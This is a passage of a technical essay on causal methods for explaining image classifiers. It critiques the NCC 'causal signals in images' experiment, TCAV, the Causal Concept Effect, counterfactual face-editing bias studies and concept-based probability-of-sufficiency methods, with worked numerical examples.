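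The meaning of the pattern is less clear. Lopez-Paz and colleagues conclude that NCC must have distinguished causal from anticausal features, since its outputs line up with the object boxes as they predicted. But they tested two claims together, that NCC can find causal direction in image features and that anticausal features tend to lie inside objects, and checked neither independently. NCC could have produced the same result by detecting some other statistical property that object features share.

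### Are wheels an effect of the car?

The prediction about object features depends on counting an object's parts as its effects. In a note in *discovering causal signals*, junshern (2021) asks whether the relation between car and wheel is "meaningful causality". There is a good case that it is not, since Chalupka and colleagues had already argued that pixels constitute a visual feature rather than cause it, and the same reasoning applies to a car and its wheels.

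Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, explain why a standard causal model cannot contain a whole together with its parts. Such a model lets us set all its variables at once, in any combination. But nobody can set LDL cholesterol to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because the parts add up to 190. In a similar example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), the hours a person spends on four kinds of activity must add up to 24. More time for one means less for another, so it is unclear which of the two a change in lifestyle intervenes on.

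The phrase "remove the car" is ambiguous. If the car includes its wheels, removing it removes them by definition, so the arrow from car to wheels is not causal. If "car" means only the body and engine, somebody could lift these away and leave four wheels on the road, so there is no arrow.

A defender could reply that the wheels are in this street only because the car drove there. That is a real causal explanation, but it describes a common cause, since the same journey brought both the body and the wheels. In the factory, the wheels come first, and workers fit them to make a finished car. By that standard, wheels would belong in the empty cell of the earlier table, as an object feature that causes the object.

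Beckers and colleagues suggest keeping such relations in the model as constraints, separate from the causal equations. The total would still have to equal the sum of its parts, but no causal arrow would have to connect them. A model of a street could likewise include both "car" and "wheels" without making either a cause of the other.

This objection doesn't apply to the bridge, the asphalt or the shadow, which are all context rather than parts of the car. But the experiment found a consistent pattern only for object features, where the supposed effects are mostly parts of the object, and none for context, where the causal relations are clearest. The hypothesis predicted this, because context can be either cause or effect, but it means that the evidence for the claim about causal direction comes mainly from cases where causation is doubtful.

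### Photographers, roads and living rooms

A photograph exists because somebody chose to take it, and that choice can create correlations. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. A flat battery and a broken starter may be unrelated in cars generally, but among the cars the mechanic sees, finding that the battery is fine makes a broken starter much more likely.

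The same can happen with a camera. Suppose a dog and a boat each appear at a beach 20% of the time, independently of each other, and a photographer takes a picture only if at least one is there. Every picture without a dog then has a boat, while only 20% of the pictures with a dog have one. Neither affects the other, and the beach isn't a confounder, since all the pictures are taken there. The image experiment added this kind of selection by keeping only photographs that contained at least one of the 20 classes. Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over selection or confounding in these collections.

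Lopez-Paz and colleagues also tried NCC on pairs of classes, and report the strongest relations in a footnote as preliminary results. NCC labelled buses as a cause of cars, and chairs as a cause of plants and sofas. It also labelled dining tables as a cause of bottles, chairs and plants, and televisions as a cause of chairs and sofas.

"Dining table causes bottle" fits the removal test well, because a bottle standing on a table needs the table. "Bus causes car" does not fit, because the cars would still be there without the bus, and a busy road is a more plausible cause of both. A sofa may face a television because somebody arranged the room that way, but both are probably there because the room is a living room.

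NCC has no separate output for such cases. In all its training pairs, one variable caused the other or the two were unrelated, so the training data included no pairs with a common cause and no arrow between them. NCC might output ½ for such a pair, but it was not trained to. *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, however, reports 80% accuracy at telling pairs with a common cause from pairs with a direct effect, using labelled examples from a competition. Mooij and colleagues added a hidden common cause to pairs with a real arrow and found that some methods still chose the direction reasonably well, but they do not claim that these methods can tell whether there is an arrow.

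### Later uses of the idea

Later papers tend to cite the image result or build on its underlying idea without repeating the experiment. The survey *A Review and Roadmap of Deep Learning Causal Discovery* (2022) describes the existence of causal signals in images as proven, which is too strong a claim to rest on a single experiment without ground truth. The reimplementation by euphoria0-0 includes a program for the image test but reports no result from it.

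Carloni and Colantonio (2023), in *Exploiting Causality Signals in Medical Images*, apply the idea of causal dispositions to prostate scans and breast tissue slides. They accept that it is more primitive than reasoning about interventions, but argue that it may be the only option when little is known in advance. They do not use NCC. Their program compares pairs of feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly a network detects a feature at each place in a single image. One of their two formulas, which comes from earlier work by other researchers, is

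P(F^i | F^j) = (max F^i × max F^j) / ΣF^j,

where the maximum and the sum run over all the places in the grid. If P(F^i | F^j) is greater than P(F^j | F^i), they treat feature i as a cause of feature j.

The numerator is the same in both directions, so the feature with the larger sum always comes out as the cause. Suppose a car feature has a maximum of 0.9 and a sum of 30, and a wheel feature has a maximum of 0.8 and a sum of 6. Then P(car | wheel) is 0.72/6 = 0.12 and P(wheel | car) is 0.72/30 = 0.024, so the car comes out as the cause. But a sky feature with a sum of 100 would come out as a cause of both. The second formula has the same weakness, though it uses a different kind of average instead of the sum.

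Carloni and Colantonio then give more weight to features that "cause" many others, which under these formulas are those with a large total or average response. They report better classification and more attention to relevant parts of the image. That may be a good reason to use the weights, but it doesn't show that the arrows are causal. The 2025 thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* still presents the asymmetries as weak causal signals about the scene.

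### Which "car" the arrow points from

The word "car" can refer to an object in the street, a label that a person typed or a score that a network computed, and the direction of causation depends on which is meant. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a later paper that shares two authors with *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, ends with an imagined conversation between two students about this direction. One sees the pixels of a handwritten digit as an effect of the writer's intention, and the other sees them as the cause of the label, as Chalupka and colleagues do.

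The 2016 preprint describes causal features both as causes of the object's presence and as causes of its class label. The conference version mentions only the object's presence. The experiment used the network's class score as a proxy for the object's presence, and feature scores as proxies for things such as wheels.

Hugo Larochelle, a machine-learning researcher who reviewed the preprint, found this choice odd. The second network computes the class scores from the 512 features, so every arrow in the classifier's graph runs from the features to the class, and none of the features can be anticausal. Lopez-Paz and colleagues overlook this when they write that the two kinds of score have no direct causal relationship because both come from the pixels. Larochelle guesses that the problem does no harm because NCC processes one feature at a time.

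A simplified model that is not in the paper supports this guess. Suppose each of 100 features measures how much car the picture contains, with its own independent error of variance 1, and the class score is their average. The error of the average has a variance of only 0.01, so the class score is very close to the true amount of car, and each feature is roughly the class score plus an unrelated error. This is an additive noise model running from class to feature, although the computation runs from feature to class. If the amounts and the errors do not follow bell curves, a program like NCC could detect that direction.

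So the scatterplots can contain information about the scene even though the program computes in the opposite direction. The model also allows a less ambitious reading of the result, which requires only that the features be noisy measurements of the object. Features that respond to the inside of the box are the most likely to be such measurements, so NCC could classify them as anticausal even if there were no causal relation between a car and its wheels.

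Under either reading, the result does not explain the classifier, because "the car causes the wheels" does not show whether the classifier needs wheels to output "car". Overwriting one of the 512 feature scores and recomputing the class score would show how much the class score depends on that feature, while overwriting the class score would leave all the features unchanged. But the feature is a number inside the network that may also respond to other round things. To measure the effect of the wheels themselves, we have to change them in the picture and run the classifier again.

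## Causal Concept Effect: changing one concept and measuring the classifier

The Causal Concept Effect, or CaCE, is the average change in a classifier's output when someone adds a concept to pictures or removes it without changing anything else. Goyal and colleagues proposed it because explanation methods based on correlation give misleading results when concepts often appear together. In their example, a classifier recognises bicycles without relying on cars, but cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training pictures. Pictures with cars therefore tend to get high "bicycle" scores, and a method that picks out concepts associated with high scores may give "car" as an explanation.

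### Concept directions inside a network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method that Goyal and colleagues mainly criticise. The user defines a concept with examples. To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one inner layer produces for each picture. It then fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

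For each zebra picture x, the program calculates how fast the "zebra" score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) stands for the activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of examples produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

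"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. Four networks were trained with different rates of wrong captions, then tested on pictures without captions to measure how much each relied on the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers some relied on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. Fifty people who saw heat maps for two of the networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

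The vector may represent more than its name suggests, however. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, one for how horizontal a bar is and one for how red it is, and the score for "horizontal" is three times the first number. Colour has no effect on this score. But if most of the red examples are horizontal, the program may arrive at v = (0.6, 0.8), so that

S(x) = 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8

for every picture. "Red" then gets a TCAV score of 1, the maximum.

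*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled and warns that the TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of another. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also produces moustaches.

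Goyal and colleagues write that TCAV relies purely on correlations, while Kim and colleagues call it a perturbation method. Each description fits one part of the method, because TCAV intervenes on the network by moving its activations, but the direction of the move depends partly on correlations among the examples.

### From concepts to an average effect

The structural causal model behind CaCE adds an equation for the concepts to the earlier one for the image, I = g(C_0, …, C_k, ε_I):

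(C_0, …, C_k) = h(ε_C).

In the new equation, the function h (unrelated to the h in TCAV) produces all the concepts from outside influences ε_C. The equation leaves unspecified how the concepts affect one another, so it allows any correlation between them. The intervention do(C_0 = 1) overwrites the first concept and leaves the others unchanged, even if some of them depend on it. This requires that the first concept can be changed alone, which is impossible if, for example, two concepts exclude each other.

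The Causal Concept Effect of C_0 on the classifier f is

CaCE(C_0, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C_0 = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C_0 = 0)],

where E_g is the average over the images that g produces. If adding a car raises the "bicycle" score from 0.7 to 0.9 in one picture and leaves it at 0.4 in another, the average effect over the two is 0.1. In a medical trial, the same quantity is called the average treatment effect. Without the interventions, the formula becomes a plain conditional difference,

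E[f(I) | C_0 = 1] − E[f(I) | C_0 = 0],

which compares existing pictures that have the concept with existing pictures that lack it.

Statisticians often remove confounding from such a comparison by making it within groups that share the same value of the confounder. In the street example, comparing daylight hours only with other daylight hours, and dark hours only with other dark hours, would show that shadows have no effect on the shops. This works only if the researcher has recorded enough of the confounders to block their influence. For a natural photograph, the confounders might include the place, the weather and the photographer's habits. Goyal and colleagues reject this adjustment because nobody knows the full causal graph behind natural images. Holding the pixels fixed would not work either, because a concept can affect the classifier only through the pixels.

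### Two ways to make pairs of pictures

The safest substitute is to control how the images are generated. A program that draws a red bar can draw the same bar in green, and the average difference in the classifier's output over many such pairs is the true effect of the color.

For other images, Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder turns z back into a picture. Both also receive the picture's class label and a label for the concept, so z doesn't have to store that information. The trained networks provide two estimates:

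- The decoder estimate starts from a random z. The decoder makes two pictures from it, with the same class label but different concept labels, and the classifier scores both.
- The encoder-decoder estimate starts from a real picture. The encoder computes its z, the decoder makes a version with the opposite concept label, and the classifier's score for this version is compared with its score for the original.

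The second estimate can explain a single picture or a chosen group, such as the pictures the classifier got wrong. In one test, Goyal and colleagues used a classifier trained on portraits in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The classifier gave one portrait with glasses a "woman" score of 0.88 and the generated version without glasses a score of 0.40, an effect of 0.48.

The generator may itself have learned a wrong association, such as drawing cars whenever it draws bicycles. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks, which they ran on coloured handwritten digits. The first uses the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. The measured effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2 (moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten scores by 1, an average change of 0.2). The second uses a dummy label assigned by coin toss,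 which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003.

Failing either check suggests that an estimate is substantially wrong, but passing both does not prove it right. The second is especially easy to pass because a coin toss is unrelated to everything else in the picture, so it does not test the harder case of a confounded concept, which is correlated with something that matters.

### Bars, bathrooms and coloured digits

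Each picture in the first experiment showed one bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. A split of 99/1 means that 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red.

The second experiment used photographs with cut-out objects, such as dogs, pasted into them, as in Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). Goyal and colleagues pasted one object, always at the same size and in the same place, into pictures of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because classifiers confuse them. With pairs that were easier to tell apart, the classifier did not use the object, and the true effect was zero.

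| Pictures and split | True effect | Decoder | Encoder-decoder | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Scenes, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Scenes, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Scenes, 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |

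The conditional difference mostly reflects the makeup of the image collection. With a 60/40 split, a perfect classifier that ignores colour gives "horizontal" an average score of 0.6 for red bars and 0.4 for green ones, a difference of 0.2. The classifier ignored colour when the split was 90/10, but at 98/2 the true effect of colour was 0.47.

The decoder estimate stays close to the true effect throughout. The encoder-decoder estimate is often about half the true effect, and for bars with a 99/50 split it misses almost all of it. Goyal and colleagues do not explain the underestimate. It occurs possibly because z still contains some information about the colour or the object, so changing the label changes the picture too little.

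On the coloured digits, where each digit had its own typical colour, both estimates were within 0.005 of the true effect in all seven versions of the collection. The conditional difference was between 1.6 and 2.1 times too large.

The table's comparison with TCAV is less fair than it looks, because TCAV measures the fraction of pictures in which a concept raises the classifier's score, no matter by how much. If red added a millionth to the score of every picture, TCAV would be 1 and CaCE practically 0, and both would be correct. Kim and colleagues also treat a TCAV score of 0.5, not 0, as the sign of a meaningless concept. The table does show that a high TCAV score is not evidence of a large effect.

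Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that TCAV is also unstable because it counts only whether S(x) is positive or negative. A slightly different set of examples can change the sign of S(x) for many pictures at once. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, which makes the score steadier, but the score still includes the effect of any concept entangled with the one being tested.

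### What a perfect generator would measure

The good results for the decoder estimate have a simple explanation, which Goyal and colleagues do not discuss. They train the generator to reproduce the distribution of pictures with a given concept label and class label. These are pictures as they occur, not pictures that somebody has altered. Suppose the training succeeds perfectly. The program draws z in the same way for both values of the concept, so for class l the decoder estimate must equal

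E[f(I) | C_0 = 1, L = l] − E[f(I) | C_0 = 0, L = l],

where L is the class label. This is the conditional difference within one class. A perfect decoder estimate therefore amounts to statistical adjustment for a single confounder, the class.

In all three collections with a known effect, the class is the only confounder, because the experimenters gave each picture its colour or object with a probability that depended only on its class. Comparing existing red horizontal bars with existing green ones would have given the same answer without a generator, provided there were enough of the rarer kind. The experiments show that the generator can learn such pictures well, but they don't test it on a problem like cars and bicycles, where the type of street may affect both.

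The decoder estimate can be wrong when the generator has no label for a concept that affects the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels portraits "woman" or "man" and responds only to lipstick, giving women a "woman" score of 0.9 with lipstick and 0.6 without. In the collection, 80% of blonde women and 50% of other women wear lipstick, but the generator has no label for it. Even a perfect generator would then produce blonde women with lipstick 80% of the time, for an average score of 0.84, and other women with lipstick 50% of the time, for an average of 0.75. The decoder estimate for blonde hair would be 0.09, although hair colour has no effect on this classifier. The encoder-decoder estimate may avoid this error if z encodes the lipstick in the original portrait, but then z may also encode the hair.

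More data would not solve the problem, because images and their labels almost never determine how an image would look if one feature were different. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove this in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, and also prove that knowing the causal graph of the labelled features is still not enough. In their example, a collection contains mostly older men and younger women, so an editor that makes a woman older may also turn her into a man.

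Making generated images more realistic may make CaCE harder to measure. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build named concepts into a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Users can switch a concept on or off, and the model changes the relevant regions while "respecting feature correlations". Preserving these correlations helps make the images plausible, but if adding blonde hair also adds lipstick, the change in the classifier's output no longer measures the effect of the hair alone.

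### Blonde hair and a borrowed reference

Goyal and colleagues also tried their method on CelebA, using a classifier that labelled portraits as male or female and "blonde hair" as the concept. Nobody can photograph the same celebrities with only their hair colour changed, so there was no true effect to compare with. They instead took reference values from another generator, StarGAN, which produces realistic changes of hair colour.

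When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training pictures were blonde, the reference effect was 0.523. The encoder-decoder estimate was 0.513, the decoder estimate was 0.585, and the conditional difference was 0.752. With a 60/40 split, the reference effect fell to 0.049, and the encoder-decoder and decoder estimates were 0.050 and 0.057.

The close match between the encoder-decoder estimate and StarGAN is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Goyal and colleagues calculated the StarGAN values by the same procedure, comparing each real portrait with an edited version. With bars and bathrooms, the autoencoder version of this procedure often gave estimates only about half the size of the true effect. The two estimates may agree on CelebA because both are accurate or because both generators changed the portraits too little.

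### Faces that people checked

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) relied on human judgement to find out what a generator had actually changed. Earlier research, using portraits of members of parliament, had found that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so skin tone and hair length were correlated, and either could have caused the errors.

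To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People rated 5,000 generated faces for skin tone, hair length, age and other attributes, and a program used the ratings to find a direction in which to shift the numbers to change each attribute. Shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the program adjusted the directions. The team then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, each set covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

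People rated these faces too, usually with five ratings per attribute. After removing children, teenagers and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two gender classifiers on 5,335 images. They fitted a statistical model that predicts errors from all the rated attributes, to correct for accidental changes by the generator. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects on errors, while the effect of skin tone was negligible. The same two classifiers had done much worse on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits.

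The generator still made unintended changes. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, which probably explains why long hair did not increase errors for men. Making a dark-skinned man look female tended to add earrings, which the researchers noticed only after collecting the ratings, and the statistical model could not correct for them. The earrings may have made dark-skinned women easier to classify and so hidden some of the effect of skin tone. The study gives good reason to doubt the earlier explanation of the errors, but it doesn't rule out an effect of skin tone.

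Balakrishnan and colleagues also state that their measurements are a property of the algorithm and do not depend on the population. This is too strong for an average effect, which can change with the mix of people. Shorter hair increased errors for women but made almost no difference for men. If it raised the error rate by 10 percentage points for women and not at all for men, the average effect would be 5 points in a population with equal numbers of each and 8 points in one that was 80% female.

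### Changing a concept in small steps

CaCE compares two values of a concept and can miss what happens between them. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) gives the example of changing a young person's hair from brown to grey and then to white. An age classifier might raise its estimate for grey hair and lower it again for white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. The classifier could then give the same estimate for brown and white hair, even though hair colour affects its output.

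The method gives an image editor a written instruction, increases the instruction's strength step by step, and runs the classifier on each version of the image. The explanation score is the average absolute change in the classifier's output per step. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. To check whether the change is noise, a program shuffles the order of the steps 10,000 times and compares the resulting scores with the original.

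One test used a classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs, another trained on light cats and dark dogs, and a third trained on ordinary pictures. The first classified 93.9% of pictures correctly when the colours matched its training data and 45.8% when they were reversed. Darkening a dog's fur changed the labels from both biased classifiers but not from the third.

Only the biased classifiers changed their labels, but their scores (0.0109 and 0.0110) were close to the unbiased classifier's (0.0099). An average over steps can therefore be a poor guide to whether a concept decides the label, and the full curve is more informative.

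Some collections of skin photographs contain coloured patches that appear mainly beside harmless moles. In a second test, Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into ten photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, without using the image editor. The classifiers had labelled all ten originals correctly. For one network design, the score was 0.00531 after training on pictures with the patches and 0.00061 after training without them. The patches made the classifier trained with them label melanomas as healthy.

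They also changed a real scene by rotating three toy animals on a turntable and photographing them. Each toy's label stayed the same, but CLIP, a network that matches pictures with written descriptions, matched the toys to their correct descriptions best when the toys stood sideways. Because the intervention was physical, no generator could have added anything to the pictures.

### Benchmarks with known effects

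Drawing images by computer gives the most thorough control over them. For the artificial birds mentioned earlier, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These allow 2,592 combinations, of which they chose 50 as species. A bird without a beak would normally be unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so the training images include birds with missing parts. The label for such a bird divides the probability equally among the species it could still be.

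Removing a part then measures its true effect on the score, without the picture being unfamiliar to the classifier. But this holds only for classifiers trained on these birds, not for those already trained on photographs. Hesse and colleagues add that their single-part test assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

Yang and Kim pasted objects into scenes, and they know only that an object matters more to one classifier than to another. One classifier was trained on pictures with dogs in every bamboo forest but in no other kind of scene, and removing the dogs reduced its accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When another was trained with dogs in all ten kinds of scene, removing them reduced accuracy only from 95% to 93%. An explanation method should therefore give the dog more importance for the first classifier, but the benchmark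 doesn't specify how much more.

Even with drawn images, a test can make a method look better than it is. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) compares concept scores with measured effects for eight pairs of features, such as red and green rectangles. For two of the pairs, the expected names, such as "striped" and "solid", were not significant, so the researchers used others, such as "bars" and "cube". Someone who doesn't already know which feature matters could not choose names this way.

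For photographs, the available references are weaker. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses known correlations in CelebA as approximate ground truth. On that basis, neckties should get a low score for the label "blonde", because a network may learn them as a shortcut when it predicts hair colour. But the explanation is supposed to show whether the network has learned that shortcut. When Russo and colleagues compare their removal method with others, they count a larger fall in the score as better, so their test has no known answer either.

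Checks on the generated pictures can be circular. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) tests whether an edit worked by running a second classifier on the result, such as one that recognises blonde hair. It trains these classifiers on ordinary data, so they may respond to lipstick as well. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) also reverses each edit and compares the result with the original picture. An edit that adds lipstick along with blonde hair would pass this check if reversing it removed both.

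Text offers a better reference for concept effects, because people can rewrite a text to change one concept. *CEBaB* (2022) provides such rewrites for measuring concept effects on sentiment classifiers. Among the explanation methods it compares, a simple baseline performed best overall. This baseline approximates each rewrite by sampling an existing text.

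## Face and object edits: whether a changed concept should change others

A car's body and wheels usually appear together in photographs. To measure how the body affects a classifier, a method must specify what happens to the wheels when the body is removed. The Causal Concept Effect leaves them in place, because it changes one concept and holds the others fixed. The alternative is to let the wheels change too, as often as they would in the world. Two recent methods for photographs differ on this choice, and both depend on image-editing software that makes mistakes.

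### Two effects of one car body

Suppose a classifier's score is

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × (car body) + 0.4 × (wheels),

where each concept counts as 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if not. Wheels are present in 90% of the images that have a car body and in 10% of the others.

The direct effect of the car body is the change in the score when the wheels stay as they are. It is 0.3, whether or not there are wheels. The total effect lets the wheels follow:

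(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) − (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.86 − 0.24 = 0.62.

The direct effect shows whether the classifier responds to the car body itself, which a developer needs to know to understand what the network has learned. The total effect measures how much the score would change if car bodies, and everything that depends on them, appeared in a scene or vanished from it. It suits someone who wants to predict the classifier's output after a city closes a street to traffic.

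Only the total effect requires an arrow from body to wheels, and the part-whole objection gives reason to doubt that arrow. If the car's presence accounts for both the body and the wheels, removing only the body would leave the wheels. The total effect would then also be 0.3, and 0.62 would just be the difference between photographs with and without car bodies. The photographs and the classifier are the same with or without the arrow, so the choice between 0.3 and 0.62 depends entirely on the assumed graph.

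### Making a face older

In December 2025, Bjøru and colleagues proposed a method in which changing one concept also changes the concepts that causally depend on it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* combines a structural causal model of named concepts, a generator that turns concepts into an image, and the classifier. The method assumes that the named concepts are independent of everything else in the picture, because otherwise changing a named concept should also change something the causal model doesn't name.

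Bjøru and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of portraits labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. One classifier labelled people as young or old, and another as attractive or not. For each classifier, they kept the attributes most strongly correlated with the label. To build each graph, a program searched the data for dependent pairs of attributes, and a language model chose the direction of each arrow. In the graph for the age classifier, arrows run from "young" to "grey hair" and "glasses", so changing "young" to false makes both more likely. The researchers imposed two constraints. They left age and gender unconnected because they considered the correlation between them in CelebA spurious, and they allowed no arrow between smiling and a big nose in the graph for the attractiveness classifier.

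Each concept also needs an equation. Grey hair depends on age and gender, and there are 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. The model gives five of them a probability above zero:

| Who has grey hair under the rule | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0.774 |
| old men | 0.151 |
| all old people | 0.071 |
| all men and old women | 0.003 |
| everybody | 0.001 |

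An old man therefore has grey hair with probability 0.226 and an old woman with probability 0.075. These figures describe photographs of celebrities, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that a model of the general population would need higher probabilities of grey hair.

The generator is StarGAN, which Goyal and colleagues had used as their reference for hair colour. It takes a portrait and a list of concept values and redraws the portrait to match the list while keeping it as close as possible to the original.

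### The probability of sufficiency

The method's explanation score is the probability of sufficiency, an idea from the causal theorist Judea Pearl. For a single image, it is

P(new label under do(concept = new value) | this image and its current label).

"Sufficient" here means that a change is enough to replace the label, whereas in ReX it means that a few pixels are enough to keep it. Unlike the Causal Concept Effect, this measure counts only changed labels, so a fall in the score from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't count if the label stays the same.

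One portrait shows a young woman whom the classifier correctly labels as young. When the program makes her old, four versions of her are possible:

| Edited portrait | Label |
|---|---|
| old, without grey hair or glasses | young |
| old, with grey hair | old |
| old, with glasses | old |
| old, with both | old |

The label changes only if making the woman older also gives her grey hair or glasses, which has a probability of 0.121 under the causal model. If the concepts were independent, the program would generate only the first version, where age alone changes, and the probability of sufficiency would be 0. For this woman, age therefore affects the label only through grey hair and glasses.

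A graph and percentages do not always settle such a question about a single case. Suppose a photograph shows a car with its wheels, and we ask whether there would have been wheels without the car body. Some scenes contain wheels but no body, such as a yard with a stack of tyres. If wheels would still be visible with a car parked in that yard, the probability is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If the car body would hide the tyres and its own wheels were out of view, the probability is 0%. Both possibilities fit the figures of 90% and 10%. Bjøru and colleagues therefore also calculate an interval that covers every set of equations consistent with the graph and the data. For the woman in the portrait, the interval is 0.121 to 0.138.

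Narrow intervals like this one are a reason to trust the equations but not the graph, which is the same throughout. An arrow that points the wrong way would make all the equations wrong together. The researchers discuss one doubtful arrow, from gender to smiling in the model for the attractiveness classifier. It might represent social expectations that affect how people behave, in which case it is a reasonable simplification, or it might reflect how the photographs were selected, in which case it does not belong in the graph.

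Across the test portraits that the classifier had labelled "young", single changes had these probabilities of producing the label "old":

| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|
| make the person old | 0.972 |
| add grey hair | 0.318 |
| add glasses | 0.002 |
| remove make-up | 0.000 |

Grey hair changed the label for 58% of the men and 18% of the women. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that such results could prompt people to look for bias in the classifier.

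The graph mattered less here than the young woman's portrait suggests. Making the person old had a 0.972 probability of changing the label with the graph and 0.966 with independent concepts, presumably because StarGAN's old faces usually include enough wrinkles to change the label by themselves. The difference was larger for make-up and the attractiveness classifier. In that graph, make-up affects how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows look. Among young women without make-up who were labelled unattractive, adding it changed the label for 41% when the nose and eyebrows could change too, and for 35% when they stayed the same.

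The researchers prefer the total effect because the direct effect depends on which concepts the vocabulary includes. The whole effect of "young" on the image counts as direct if it is the only concept, but its direct effect is zero if the vocabulary also includes every physical sign of age. The total effect has the advantage of avoiding this dependence, but it depends on the collection of images. If hedges hid the wheels of half the cars, wheels would be visible in only 45% of the images with a car body. The total effect in the earlier example would then be 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.44, even though the classifier had not changed.

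### Comparison with Grad-CAM

Bjøru and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a few of the portraits. In portraits of a man and a woman labelled "young", it highlighted the man's chin and the area around the woman's eyes. According to the concept method, grey hair would change the man's label, and glasses would change neither person's label. For the young woman in the four-version example, Grad-CAM highlighted the eyes in the original and the forehead and chin in the aged portrait that the classifier still labelled young.

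Bjøru and colleagues object that a heat map doesn't show what change would alter the label, or which aspect of a chin matters. That is fair, but the comparison covers only a handful of portraits with no ground truth, so it cannot show which method is more accurate. The heat maps also expose a limit of the concept method, which can explain a label only through the concepts in its vocabulary, such as hair, glasses or make-up. If the man's jawline influences the classifier, those explanations will miss it.

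A comparison with TCAV is more informative because both methods use the same concepts. Arched eyebrows received the highest TCAV scores for "attractive", 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men, but adding them changed the label for only 3.4% of young women and 0.3% of young men. TCAV ignores the size of an effect, which explains part of the gap. Other concepts that accompany arched eyebrows in the examples may explain another part.

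### Removing objects one at a time

OCCAM, which Russo and colleagues published in May 2026, needs neither a causal graph nor a fixed list of concepts. For each image, it works as follows:

1. A multimodal language model, Gemma 3, looks at the image and names concepts in it.
2. A segmentation program, SAM3, finds the pixels that belong to each name. OCCAM drops any concept for which it finds none.
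3. An inpainting program, LaMa, removes one concept and fills the hole.
4. OCCAM records how far the original label's score falls.

The results go into an ontology, a database with formally defined types of entries and relations. It links each image to its label, its concepts and the measured effect on the score of removing each concept. A language model can query the database and write a report on a whole class. The links contain no evidence that one concept in a scene causes another, although Russo and colleagues say that this approach exposes latent causal relations between concepts.

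OCCAM appears to measure direct effects, since it leaves the rest of the picture alone. However, the region it removes depends on what the segmentation program includes under a name. In the car example, deleting a region called "car" that includes the wheels lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2. The drop of 0.7 is the effect of removing the body and wheels together, not the direct or total effect of the body.

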